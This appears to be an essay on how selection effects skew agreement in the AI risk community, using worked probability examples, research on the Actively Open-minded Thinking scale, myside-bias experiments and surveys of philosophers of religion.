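This may help explain why disagreements last. In a forum comment on Aumann's agreement theorem, Trammell noted that private information isn't enough to explain a persistent public disagreement. If people think that someone who disagrees with them is as rational as they are, the disagreement itself should lead them to revise their views. But in the five-round example, a believer who asks a sceptic for her reason hears one that almost everyone the believer knows considers a mistake. The believer may conclude that the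 sceptic is less careful than she is, and so see no need to revise her own view.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Noosphere89's post, questioned the idea that people hear arguments in order and stop when they get fed up with one. He suggested a model in which people engage with all the arguments at different rates and get fed up with the case as a whole, though he didn't think the change made much difference.

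Steiner is probably right about who remains, since people who find the arguments weak will still leave sooner. But his version changes how believers and sceptics would explain their views. A believer might reject one or two of the arguments and stay because she liked the rest, so the group would disagree more about individual steps. A sceptic might have no particular objection and say only that the case didn't add up. Believers who expect a critic to identify the faulty step could easily dismiss that answer, even if it is a fair judgement of a long argument.

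### What a believer's agreement is worth

An outsider who can't assess the arguments herself might ask someone who knows them well. How much she should learn from the answer depends on how she found that person.

Suppose that each round persuades 80% of its hearers if the claim is true and 70% if it is false. The outsider goes to a meeting of people who have reached the fifth and final round, picks one and learns that he accepts its argument. This is only slightly more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, by a ratio of 1.14 to 1. His acceptance of the earlier rounds adds no further evidence, because everyone at the meeting had accepted them.

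If she instead picks someone at random from the original thousand, has him hear all five rounds and finds that he accepts them all, she learns more. The chance of this is 33% if the claim is true and 17% if it is false, a ratio of about 1.95 to 1. The two people may have read the same texts and reached the same view, but the second could have dropped out in any of the five rounds, while she found the first among people who had all stayed through the first four.

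If the outsider's own estimate was 10%, agreement from the person at the meeting should raise it to 11.3%, and agreement from someone picked at random should raise it to 17.8%. If she treats the person at the meeting as a random pick, she will raise her estimate by about six times as much as she should.

The agreement is even weaker evidence for the claim if some people are easily persuaded. Suppose again that half of the thousand accept any round with 90% probability, whether or not the claim is true. The other half accept each round with 70% probability if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. Across both halves, round one still persuades 80% of people if the claim is true and 70% if it is false.

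| Whose acceptance the outsider learns of | Chance of acceptance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Odds in favour of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-five hearer, everyone equally persuadable | 80% | 70% | 1.14 to 1 |
| Random person who hears all five rounds, everyone equally persuadable | 33% | 17% | 1.95 to 1 |
| Round-five hearer, half easily persuaded | 84.6% | 86.5% | 0.98 to 1 |
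| Random person who hears all five rounds, half easily persuaded | 38% | 31% | 1.22 to 1 |

In the third row, people who reach round five are slightly more likely to agree if the claim is false than if it is true. A false claim drives away more of the people who respond to the quality of the arguments, so a larger share of those who remain would have accepted almost anything. The reversal is tiny and depends on the numbers chosen, but it means that strong agreement among the best informed can carry no information about whether the claim is true.

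An outsider can learn more from a rejection than from an acceptance at the same depth. When everyone is equally persuadable, someone who reaches round five has a 20% chance of rejecting that round's argument if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. A rejection is therefore evidence against the claim by 1.5 to 1, which is stronger than the evidence for it from an acceptance.

But the filter doesn't count against the claim, because true claims go through it too. If 80% of the people who heard each round accepted it, 410 of the thousand would hear round five and 328 would accept it. Believers would still dominate the later rounds, and sceptics would still leave at different steps. An outsider who learns that a field's agreement arose this way should go back to roughly the estimate she would have had without knowing about the agreement, but she has no reason to go below it.

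The same caution applies to agreement among sceptics. The case that AI risk is overblown also has several rounds of argument and reply, and the people who know it best are mostly those who found the opening argument appealing. This filter is only one factor in how far an outsider should defer to a field with skewed membership.

### Exceptional minds and poor critics

Noosphere89 adds that if performance in a field is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people achieve far more than everyone else, a small group might hold an extreme view because its members understand arguments or data that others can't follow, or because the filter selected people with that view. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell which. Noosphere89 thinks this explains at least some of the scepticism towards groups that make surprising claims.

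Whether a small group is likely to be ahead depends on the field. According to a passage Noosphere89 quotes, ability matters especially in mathematics and theoretical physics, where the number of people who could make a given discovery falls off quickly. The passage adds that machine learning also rewards ability but has depended heavily on experiment and engineering. This suggests that a few people are less likely to be far ahead of their peers in machine learning than in physics. However, much of the case for AI risk concerns future systems that nobody can experiment on yet, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it might seem.

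Raemon, another commenter, objected that the post asks whom to defer to without looking at what the critics say. Raemon had held back for some time because the arguments were complicated, and a clever case might be convincing without being true. Over four years, Raemon's mind changed partly because of replies from critics, including Hanson, who engaged with the arguments but didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Raemon has since found critics who deal with most of the real points. Raemon thinks none of them has shown that AI isn't extremely risky, but that some offer perspectives that might change what people should do about it.

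Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is evidence for the arguments, but said the selection effect is so strong and hard to remove that arguments can provide only limited evidence.

Both points can be right, and the disagreement is about how much the filter weakens the evidence. Suppose that if a claim is true, a reader will find the published criticism poor 90% of the time, because there is little good criticism to make. If the claim is false and able doubters stay long enough to write about it, that might happen only 30% of the time. Poor criticism would then favour the claim by 3 to 1. But if most able doubters leave early because of the filter, the published criticism might be poor 70% of the time even though the claim is false, and the ratio would fall to about 1.3 to 1.

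Raemon's evidence is still better than a count of believers, because Raemon judged the exchanges directly and began while unconvinced. Someone who judges the sceptics only after accepting the whole case is in a worse position because, by Trammell's argument, she would find most of their reasons mistaken whether or not the claim was true.

### How a weak opening removes future critics

1a3orn, a commenter quoted by Noosphere89, pointed out that a movement with a worse argument at some stage should face fewer objections at later stages, because the people who would have raised them have already left.

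Suppose round one contains an obvious flaw, so only 20% of the thousand accept it, while 70% of the people who hear each later round still accept it. In the original example, 532 people left in rounds two through five, so they had heard more than the opening argument when they rejected the case. With the weak opening, only 152 people leave in those rounds. If each person who leaves in those rounds has a one in 500 chance of writing a strong critique of the later arguments, the chance of at least one such critique falls from 66% to 26%.

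The weak opening also reduces the movement's supporters from 168 to 48. If everyone is equally persuadable, believers and informed critics decline in the same proportion. The movement still gains, because one good refutation may be enough to defeat the case, and with fewer informed critics it is less likely that anyone will write it. If some people are more easily persuaded than others, the proportions change too. Suppose half the people are easily persuaded, and 60% of them accept the flawed opening, compared with 10% of the others. Then 86% of the 350 people who hear round two are easily persuaded, compared with 64% when the opening is sound.

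1a3orn compared this to an advance-fee scam, in which the victim pays a small sum in the hope of receiving a fortune. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley describes the scammer's problem as telling likely victims from people who will take up his time and pay nothing. Most people find tales of West African riches comical, and Herley argues that this helps the scammer, because an email that repels all but the most gullible leaves him with the most promising targets.

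Neither participant meant the comparison to accuse believers of fraud. Noosphere89 was writing about people who are trying to find the truth. 1a3orn agreed, and said that natural selection among belief systems would favour this structure whatever their members intend. A belief system can also benefit from an abrasive leader, because fewer people will bother to read him and his followers will notice that nobody refutes him. Noosphere89 concluded that politeness helps people reason well.

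1a3orn's argument does not show that the case for AI risk has such a weak early step. A true claim can have a bad popular introduction, and it would then also lose critics who might have corrected errors in its later steps.

### Screens that reward depth

Organisations such as MATS treat familiarity with the arguments as a sign that an applicant takes them seriously. Suppose a fellowship accepts only people who can discuss the material in round five. In the example with 70% acceptance in each round, all 168 people who accept the whole case meet this requirement, but only 72 of the 832 who reject it do (9%). This gap arises even though the fellowship never asks what anyone concluded.

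A lower requirement produces a smaller skew. If the fellowship asks only for familiarity with round three, 322 of the 832 doubters qualify, or 39%. Believers then make up 34% of eligible people, compared with 70% under the stricter rule and 17% of the original thousand. So an organiser who requires more reading to get better-informed applicants will also get a larger share who agree.

The number of rounds someone reads is a reasonable measure of effort but a poor measure of openness. Someone who left at round one had less reason to read on than the people who stayed, but may have judged that round just as carefully. Doubters who read every round anyway will pass the test, but they are a minority.

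Interviews can add a further skew if the interviewers believe the case for AI risk. Suppose an interviewer asks an applicant for her strongest objection to the argument about loss of control. She stopped following the arguments at round two, so she gives the objection that made her stop, without knowing the standard reply. The interviewer has known that reply for years and accepts it, so he thinks she has made an elementary mistake. An applicant who stopped at round four will seem better informed, but she will still have rejected a step that everyone on the panel accepts. A panel can reject many sceptics in this way, each for what looks like a specific error.

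The filter also continues during a course. Suppose ten people with a risk estimate of 30% and ten with an estimate of 2% begin a reading group. Over several weeks, two of the first ten and six of the second ten drop out. The average estimate rises from 16% to almost 21%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the organisers survey only the people who finish, they may mistake this rise for an effect of the course.

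Entry into the field as a whole can work like a series of rounds, with an introductory course leading to a longer one, then a fellowship and then a job. Suppose that 80% of people with high estimates of AI risk and 60% of equally able people with low estimates get through each of these four stages, with those who choose not to continue counted as not getting through. At any one stage, the first group's pass rate is only a third higher, which an organiser with a few dozen applicants could easily put down to chance. Over four stages, the advantage multiplies to about 3.2 to 1. If the two groups started out equal in size, 76% of the people who get jobs will have high estimates.

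## Can openness be measured without rewarding agreement?

Reading requirements favour people who believe AI risk arguments, because they tend to read further. An organisation could try to avoid this by measuring openness directly, either with a questionnaire or by asking interviewers to judge how well applicants engage. Psychologists have worked on such a questionnaire for more than 25 years, but for much of that time it partly measured how religious people were.

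### The Actively Open-minded Thinking scale

In the 1980s the psychologist Jonathan Baron described actively open-minded thinking, a disposition that centers on being willing to look for evidence against one's own view and take it into account. Keith Stanovich and Richard West turned the idea into a widely used questionnaire in 1997. Respondents say how far they agree with statements such as "A person should always consider new possibilities". Researchers reverse the scoring for statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", so disagreeing with them raises the score.

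Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, describe how the actively open-minded thinking scale changed. In 1999 Stanovich's group added nine statements about how people treat their beliefs, inspired by a theory that some people see their beliefs as part of who they are. By 2007 the scale had 41 items. The group cut it to 30 in 2016, partly because some older items required a progressive worldview for a high score. One such item treated looking to religious authorities on moral questions as closed-minded, but no item asked about relying on secular authorities, such as a university bioethicist.

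The scale is popular for good reasons. High scorers do better on many reasoning problems, including ones with a tempting wrong answer, often even after researchers control for cognitive ability. The 30-item version correlated with all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking. High scorers are also less superstitious and less likely to believe conspiracy theories. An organisation that wanted open-minded recruits could reasonably have chosen this questionnaire.

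A screening program would probably have used a short version of the open-mindedness scale, as many researchers did, but the short versions showed a much stronger negative correlation with religiosity than the longer ones. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means two quantities are unrelated and −1 means one falls at a constant rate as the other rises. Stanovich and Toplak had found correlations of about −.25 to −.40 between open-mindedness and religiosity in more than a dozen studies using their own longer scales. Piazza and Landy, using a seven-item form, reported correlations between −.58 and −.70 with five measures of religious belief. Two other teams, using eight-item forms, reported −.61 and −.67.

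The table shows how such correlations would affect a screen that admits everyone in the top half of the scale. It assumes that open-mindedness scores and religiosity both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation with religiosity | Pass rate, more religious half | Pass rate, less religious half | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −.65 | 27% | 73% | 2.6 |
| −.42 | 36% | 64% | 1.8 |
| −.30 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| −.20 | 44% | 56% | 1.3 |

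The skew grows as the screen gets stricter. Admitting only the top tenth would give the more religious half of applicants about 36% of the places at a correlation of −.20 and about 8% at −.65.

### What respondents took "belief" to mean

Stanovich and Toplak traced the excess to the kind of item the group had added in 1999, which they now call belief revision items. An example is "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence". These made up 24% of the 41-item scale and 30% of the 30-item scale. In the short forms they made up between 50% and 71%, because researchers who shortened the scale had kept the items that seemed most central to the concept.

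None of these items specifies which belief the respondent should have in mind. A secular person might think of something easy to give up, such as a preference for one supermarket's deli counter over another's, while a religious person might take "belief" to mean faith in God. Both may be equally willing to change their minds about supermarkets and equally unwilling to do so about what matters most to them, but the secular person gets the higher score. Stanovich and Toplak suggest asking the secular person whether new evidence would change her view that voting against Donald Trump in 2020 was right, and they doubt she would agree as readily.

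They tested this explanation in 2019. In data they already had, the belief revision items correlated more strongly with religiosity and political ideology than the other items did, but the other items predicted superstition and conspiracy beliefs just as well. The belief revision items therefore raised the scale's correlation with religiosity without improving its predictions of those beliefs. In a new experiment, they found that the word "belief" affected highly religious respondents differently from others and inflated the correlation with religiosity.

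Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on 539 Americans in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*. They randomly gave each person either an eight-item scale about "beliefs" or a version that mostly replaced the word with "opinions".

| Correlation of the openness score with | "Beliefs" version | "Opinions" version |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −.42 | −.20 |
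| Traditional moral values | −.37 | −.17 |
| Conservative political opinions | −.55 | −.36 |
| Conspiracy beliefs | −.20 | −.25 |
| Paranormal beliefs | −.14 | −.22 |
| Acceptance of mainstream science | .40 | .39 |
| Moral values of care and fairness | .12 | .48 |

The new wording halved the link with religious belief and kept the links with conspiracy theories, the paranormal and science. It also reduced the share of people scoring at or below the midpoint, which the researchers treat as resistance to evidence, from 43% with the "beliefs" version to 20.4% with the "opinions" version.

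The experiment doesn't show that one word accounts for the whole difference, because Pennycook and colleagues also rewrote two items more heavily. For example, they replaced a statement that no one can talk the respondent out of something she knows is right. They also note that people may be more willing to change opinions, which can be matters of taste, than beliefs about facts. The last row of the table suggests that a rewording can weaken one unwanted link and strengthen another. People who value kindness and fairness scored much higher on the new version, perhaps because saying they could be persuaded sounds considerate.

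The test marked religious people down by mistake, which Stanovich and Toplak attribute to their own "secular biases". They say they would have noticed sooner if the correlations had gone the other way. Stanovich told The College Fix that he wanted to publish the 2019 study quickly to correct an error he had helped to create. People who run AI safety programmes are in a similar position. If a question on their form favoured people with high risk estimates, the results would look normal to them, because the successful applicants would resemble the staff.

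### The correlation that remains

In 2023 Stanovich and Toplak published a 13-item scale that mostly replaces "belief" with words such as "opinion". They expected open-mindedness to still correlate with religiosity at about −.20 to −.30. They think this is because high scorers are willing to set aside an answer that feels natural and imagine that something else is true, whereas low scorers are more comfortable with intuition and with what they have absorbed in familiar surroundings.

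Other explanations are possible. Open-minded people may be more likely to leave the religion they grew up in, so the correlation would reflect a real link between openness and belief. Or some of the remaining items may still suit secular people better. Since researchers measured openness and religiosity at the same time, we can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right.

One way to make progress is to check whether the scale and the suspected bias predict different beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak did this for politics in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, giving the 13-item scale to about 680 people. Its correlation with religiosity was −.33, slightly stronger than they had predicted, and its correlation with liberal ideology was .36. If the scale merely measured liberalism, high scorers should also have been more likely to hold the other views that liberals favour. But left-wing authoritarianism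 correlated positively with liberalism (.32) and negatively with open-mindedness (−.20), as did the belief that the Trump campaign had staged the attempt on his life in July 2024 (.34 and −.15).

Stanovich and Toplak tested nine contested claims in all, each chosen to appeal to liberals. Liberals were more likely to accept every one, but open-minded people were not significantly more likely to accept any of them. This is good evidence that the repaired scale measures something besides political agreement. It is weaker evidence that the scale has no political skew left, because all nine claims appealed to the same side. Stanovich and Toplak defend this choice by arguing that answers to conservative claims would be hard to interpret, since open-minded people might reject those claims either because the claims are dubious or because the people are liberal.

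A fellowship that found a correlation between openness scores and risk estimates would not know what caused it. The questions might favour believers, or open-minded people might hear the arguments and rightly conclude that the risk is high. The fellowship could look for cases where openness and agreement would lead to different responses, such as a weak argument for high AI risk that circulates among believers. If believers with high openness scores reject it more often than believers with low scores, the test is measuring something other than agreement.

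*Cognitive styles and psi* used a ten-item version of the scale among other measures. According to its title, researchers of psychic phenomena have cognitive styles closer to those of sceptics than to those of lay believers. This offers some hope that informed people on opposite sides can resemble each other.

Some studies still use the scale without this correction. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* includes an item about evidence "that goes against their beliefs", as does *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?* The second study used a seven-item version, and the researchers dropped two items because the set had low internal consistency.

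Short forms can also miss parts of what the full test measures. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman (2017), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, gave the 41-item scale to 2,735 Finnish volunteers and found that it measured four things, some of them attitudes to knowledge and others attitudes to people. Four of the seven items in the common short form measured just one of these, which the paper calls fact resistance. The short form correlated at only .60 with the full scale, compared with .91 for a 17-item version that covered all four. An organisation that took a few plausible items from a long test might therefore measure something narrower than it intended.

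### Matched questions about AI risk

To check whether a question favours one side, researchers can write a mirror-image version and see who scores higher on it. Stanovich's Quillette essay *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down* (2021) describes how Conway and colleagues did this with a measure of authoritarianism. An old item praised honouring "the ways of our forefathers", obeying the authorities and getting rid of the "rotten apples". Conservatives tended to score higher on items like this. Conway's team kept the sentence's structure but substituted progressive thinking, liberal authorities and conservative rotten apples, and liberals then scored higher. The researchers needed both versions to see that the original items had measured authoritarianism combined with a particular set of views.

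The same check is possible for a question about AI. Suppose a programme tries to measure openness by asking applicants how far they agree with the statement "I am willing to take seriously that AI could end humanity." An applicant who already puts the risk at 30% can agree without being open to anything, since she is only agreeing to take her own view seriously. An applicant who puts it at 0.01% has to agree to spend time on a view she finds far-fetched. A matched item would be "I am willing to take seriously that the risk of AI ending humanity is negligible", which is harder for the first applicant to agree with than for the second.

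These two statements aren't quite equal, because the first is only about whether something could happen, which a person with a very low estimate can easily accept, while the second is about how likely it is. A better pair would state probabilities on both sides, such as a risk above 10% and a risk below 0.1%.

The following scores are invented for illustration. Three applicants answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

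| Applicant | Risk estimate | Would take seriously a risk above 10% | Would take seriously a risk below 0.1% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, open | 30% | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Tom, open | 0.01% | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Leon, closed | 30% | 6 | 1 | 7 |

If the form contains only the first item and requires a score of 5, the programme admits Priya and Leon and rejects Tom. Priya and Leon have the same estimate, and one of them won't listen to the other side. With both items and a required total of 9, the programme admits Priya and Tom.

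Matching also helps with vague words. The Quillette essay criticises a study that treated people as denying reality if they disagreed that "we will soon experience a major environmental catastrophe", but never defined "soon", "major" or "catastrophe". An applicant who declines to say that she is "concerned about catastrophic risks from AI" may doubt the danger, or may just read "catastrophic" more strictly than the person who wrote the form.

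Tests of knowledge can build in a conclusion in the same way. The essay reports research by Dan Kahan on quizzes of scientific knowledge. Removing questions about human-caused climate change and evolution weakened the link between knowledge and liberalism. It also made the quiz a better measure of knowledge, because people used their answers to those questions to signal which group they belonged to. If an AI safety course asks applicants to "explain why an advanced AI would resist being switched off", the question assumes a disputed claim. An applicant who doubts the claim must either write as though she accepts it or use her answer to challenge the question. If the course instead asked her to explain the argument for the claim and where it is weakest, she could show the same knowledge without pretending to agree.

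Applicants to a fellowship can still guess what the organisation wants to hear, however well it words its questions, and few will write that they ignore evidence. Stanovich removed a related test of attitudes to science from his own battery because graduates learn at university which answers to give. He compares this to handing half the respondents the answer sheet.

### Open-minded people still favour their own side

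Even honest answers to an open-mindedness scale don't show how fairly people judge arguments, which is what an organisation most needs to know. Stanovich and Toplak report that people who score high on the scale don't judge arguments more fairly, although Baron thought of open-minded thinking largely as a way to avoid myside bias.

Toplak and Stanovich asked people to list arguments on both sides of various issues. People listed more for their own side, and this bias was just as strong among those with higher openness scores. Macpherson and Stanovich tested both the arguments people produced and how they judged evidence, and none of the four correlations with thinking dispositions was significant. Kahan and Corbin found that liberals and conservatives with high openness scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores, although a later study by Stenhouse and colleagues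 found no difference in either direction.

This finding has been slow to spread. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman wrote that the scale successfully measures the absence of myside bias, citing a 2008 study by Stanovich and West. Stanovich himself describes the relationships that study found as negligible. *The Ideological Turing Test*, which tests open-mindedness through behaviour, also cites work by Stanovich and West as showing that high scorers judge arguments independently of their own views. Stanovich and West's first study, from 1997, did find this, but the later studies that Stanovich and Toplak review found no sign that high scorers show less myside bias.

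The scale does predict success on problems where common knowledge gets in the way of logic. Stanovich and Toplak think its failure here comes from the kind of belief at stake. A person who learned that roses on another planet are always brown would readily accept it. If she learned that the inhabitants considered left-handed people morally inferior, she would argue against their view. Her own belief about left-handed people is a conviction, tied to her values and her sense of who she is, and observation can't settle it. Baron's compatible explanation is that people sincerely endorse the norms of good thinking and follow them in most areas, but fail to follow them in some areas where they feel strongly committed.

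AI risk estimates probably fall somewhere between the two. Some parts of the case can be tested, such as whether present systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. But nobody can check the probability of a catastrophe by observation, and many people's estimates are tied to their views about technology companies, progress and their own careers. Someone who has left a job to work on AI safety has a strong personal stake in a high estimate, and someone who has built a career on developing AI has a similar stake in a low one.

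According to Stanovich and Toplak, people who show a lot of myside bias on one subject don't tend to show a lot on another, while some beliefs reliably provoke more of it than others. If so, an applicant's fairness about tax policy is a poor guide to how she will treat arguments about AI. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that researchers have to give people evidence against a particular belief they hold and see how they respond. An AI safety programme would therefore have to test applicants who believe the risk is high with a good case that it is low, and doubters with a good case that it is high.

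### When an interviewer does the scoring

Someone has to judge how an applicant responds to such a case, and the judge has views too. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes an experiment with 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method supported which side. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used.

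Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, thought of more objections to them and judged them weaker. They thought harder about these arguments, but mostly to look for faults.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested advanced science students and then practising scientists who disagreed about extrasensory perception. Both groups rated research reports higher when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs. The effect was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly.

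The 1979 paper also claimed that mixed evidence pushes opposing groups further apart, but later research has supported this less well than the bias in ratings. Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) reports three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, in which people generally moved in the direction of the evidence they read, even when it went against their views. So people can rate an opposing argument lower and still learn something from it. A meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives in the United States are about equally biased towards their own side, though Baron and Jost have disputed this.

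There is also a dispute about what the ratings show. *Analytic Thinking and Political Belief Updating* points out that experiments on political bias tend to measure people's identities and worldviews but neglect their more specific prior beliefs. A conservative may doubt a study on gun control out of loyalty to her side, or because she knows of other studies that found the opposite. The reason matters a great deal for deciding whether she is irrational, but it matters less to an applicant rejected for similar doubts, who gets the same low mark either way.

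Koehler argued that the pattern could be defensible, and a simple calculation applies his point to an interview. Suppose half of all applicants think carefully, and that careful applicants correctly judge a certain argument about AI risk 90% of the time, while careless ones do so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an interviewer who is 90% sure that the argument is sound should think an applicant who accepts it is 62% likely to be careful, and one who rejects it 26% likely. An interviewer who is 90% sure that the argument is unsound should reverse these figures. Only an interviewer who thinks the argument equally likely to be sound or unsound would learn nothing from the applicant's verdict.

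None of these interviewers is making a reasoning error. But suppose the first admits only people she thinks are more likely than not to be careful. Everyone she admits accepts the argument, so their unanimous agreement reflects her opinion and gives no further reason to believe the argument. Her method could still pick good thinkers if her confidence is justified, but it can't provide an independent check on whether it is.

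Most interviewers consider the quality of a candidate's reasoning as well as the conclusion. "Quality of engagement" on a scoring sheet is supposed to measure that reasoning, but the experiments suggest two ways a reviewer's own view can still affect the score.

The first is the extra scrutiny that Edwards and Smith observed. Suppose every follow-up question has a 20% chance of exposing a gap in an applicant's knowledge, and an interviewer asks two such questions when she agrees with an applicant and five when she disagrees. An applicant she agrees with has a 36% chance of showing a gap, while an equally knowledgeable applicant she disagrees with has a 67% chance. If she believes the case for AI risk, her notes will tend to record more mistakes by doubters than by believers who know just as much. The mistakes are real, so a colleague who checks the notes won't find anything unfair in them.

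The second is a general score that drifts towards rewarding agreement. "Quality of engagement" resembles the broad verdicts on which Koehler found the larger effect. Even a small drift can have a large effect on admissions, especially in more selective programmes. Suppose reviewers mark applicants out of 10, marks follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and reviewers give half a point less to equally good applicants who disagree with them. With a pass mark of 7.5, about 16% of those who agree get in, compared with 9% of those who disagree. With a pass mark of 9, the figures are 2.3% and 1.0%.

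None of these experiments involved reviewers choosing applicants, and reviewers may be less biased than students judging studies of the death penalty. Some organisers want critics and may rate a thoughtful dissenter more highly. But philosophers, who assess arguments for a living, tend to rate arguments about God in line with their own beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak also report that myside bias is independent of intelligence and education, so skill alone offers little protection against it.

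An organisation could measure its reviewers' bias with the design that Lord, Ross and Lepper used. It could take past applications, with permission, and write a second version of each in which the applicant reasons equally carefully to the opposite conclusion about AI risk. Half the reviewers would score one version and half the other, without knowing that a second existed. Making the two versions equally good would be hard, and a panel made up only of people who believe in AI risk would be badly suited to judge whether they were.

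## What does philosophy of religion show about a field people enter to study one question?

Even if an AI safety programme wrote fair questions and hired fair reviewers, its entrants could lean towards high risk estimates because most doubters never applied. Philosophy of religion suggests how large such a skew can become. Much of the field's work concerns arguments for and against the existence of God. A graduate student can enter the field without holding any particular view about God, as long as she finds the arguments worth years of her time.

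### Who specialises in arguments about God

The PhilPapers Surveys, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, covered philosophers in 2009 and 2020. In 2009, 72.3% of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 12% of other philosophers. Only 47 specialists took part, so five different answers would have moved their figure by more than ten points. But Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt found almost the same share in a 2011–2012 survey of 802 people, most of them graduate students or PhD-holders in philosophy. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) presents these results alongside those of another survey she published in 2017. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) gives the newest figures.

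| Survey | Specialists taking part | Theists among specialists | Theists among other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers, 2009 | 47 | 72.3% | about 12% |
| De Cruz and De Smedt, 2011–12 | 271 | 73.1% | 23.9% |
| De Cruz, published 2017 | 119 | 60.5% | 15% |
| PhilPapers, 2020 | 141 | 78% | 17% |

The 2020 shares are higher partly because Bourget and Chalmers left out everyone who chose neither theism nor atheism. Skeptic Ink's *80 of specialists believe in god* (2013) gives the 2009 results on the same basis. Atheists made up 20.87% of specialists and 86.78% of other philosophers, so 79% and 13% were theists. The specialists' views therefore hardly changed in eleven years. The gap between specialists and others was also by far the largest that Bourget and Chalmers found on any subject. The two groups differed nearly as much on why the laws of physics seem finely tuned for life,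 which 74% of specialists and 13% of others explained by design.

Kraay's *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion* (2013) gives the counts for a wider group from the 2009 survey, 1,803 people with doctorates in philosophy. Of the 295 who accepted or leaned towards theism, 70 (24%) specialised in philosophy of religion. Of the 1,257 who accepted or leaned towards atheism, 20 (1.6%) did. Theists were therefore about 15 times as likely as atheists to be specialists. In the example of a fellowship with a reading test, people with high estimates of AI risk were only three times as likely to get in.

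The survey recorded what people believed after they had joined the field, so this ratio doesn't measure only who chose to enter it. If studying the arguments turns atheists into theists, that change accounts for some of the difference.

### How each side rates the arguments

De Cruz and De Smedt also asked their respondents to rate the strength of arguments for theism, such as the argument from beauty, and arguments for atheism, such as the argument from evil. Theists and atheists each rated the arguments for their own position as stronger than the other group did.

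This need not be bias, because the two sides may disagree about an argument's premises. An atheist can accept the argument from beauty for God's existence only if he grants that beauty needs an explanation beyond nature, which he probably doesn't believe.

The argument from evil is easier for its opponents to appreciate. The argument is that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow the suffering in the world. A theist already agrees that people suffer and thinks of God as good and all-powerful. She can therefore feel the argument's force and still believe in God, because she thinks other considerations outweigh it.

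In *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?*, Kevin Tobia offers another explanation. Respondents saw only the titles of the arguments, so he suggests that theists may have recalled the best version of each argument for theism while atheists recalled a worse one, and the reverse for arguments against it. Both sides could then have fairly judged the versions they had in mind.

To rule out differences in memory, Tobia gave 64 readers of a philosophy of religion blog two arguments written out in full. The first assumes that a maximally great being is possible, meaning one that is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good and exists in every possible world. Under a standard assumption of logic, it follows that such a being exists. The second assumes that it is possible that no such being exists, and concludes in the same way that none does. The two arguments have the same form,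 so anyone who thinks the conclusion follows in one should think it follows in the other. But 88% of theists called the first argument valid, and only 65% called the second valid.

Atheists and agnostics showed no significant difference on validity, though there were only about ten of each. Theists and atheists each rated the argument for their own side as stronger. On a ten-point scale, theists put the argument for the being 2.4 points above its mirror image, and atheists put it 1.2 points below. So Tobia's explanation from memory is incomplete, even if it explains some of the ratings that De Cruz and De Smedt collected.

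Some arguments about AI risk also rest on premises that only one side accepts, and an applicant's rating of those will mostly reflect what she already believes. Other arguments may divide people less. Doubters and believers might agree, for instance, on the strength of the objection that past forecasts about new technologies have mostly been poor. An organiser can't tell by introspection which arguments divide people less. She would have to ask people on both sides to rate the same list of arguments, written out in full, and look for small gaps between their ratings.

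### Did the arguments change their minds?

For her 2018 study, De Cruz recruited philosophers of religion through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and asked them open questions about how they came to the field and what happened to their beliefs. Of the 139 whose replies she analysed, about 61% were theists, nearly all Christian, 18% were atheists and 6% were agnostics. Only 30% worked at faith-based institutions, so hiring by religious universities can't explain most of the skew.

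Two coders sorted the reasons people gave for specialising, and a reply could count under several headings.

| Reason for specialising | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Religious identity or experience | 36% |
| Philosophical interest | 33.1% |
| Education, such as an inspiring teacher | 20.1% |
| Interest in religion as culture, history or society | 14.4% |
| Religious upbringing | 10.8% |
| Spreading or defending a view | 7.2% |

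In all, 43.9% mentioned upbringing, identity or both. This is selection, but not quite the same as choosing a field because one expects its claims to be true. One atheist had been a committed Christian as a child, lost her faith during a first-year philosophy course, and had been trying to understand what happened to her ever since. Religion mattered to her whether or not God existed, and many people who never believed lack that reason to care.

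The ten people who wanted to spread or defend their views were all Christians. De Cruz concludes that the field isn't mainly apologetics, the defence of a faith, though some of her respondents complained that it is. But 14.4% of respondents treated their philosophy as secondary to their religion, while 6.5% gave philosophy the final word. One respondent in the first group wrote that he would recheck his reasoning if philosophy contradicted the plain reading of Scripture, so an outsider can learn very little about the arguments from his agreement with theism.

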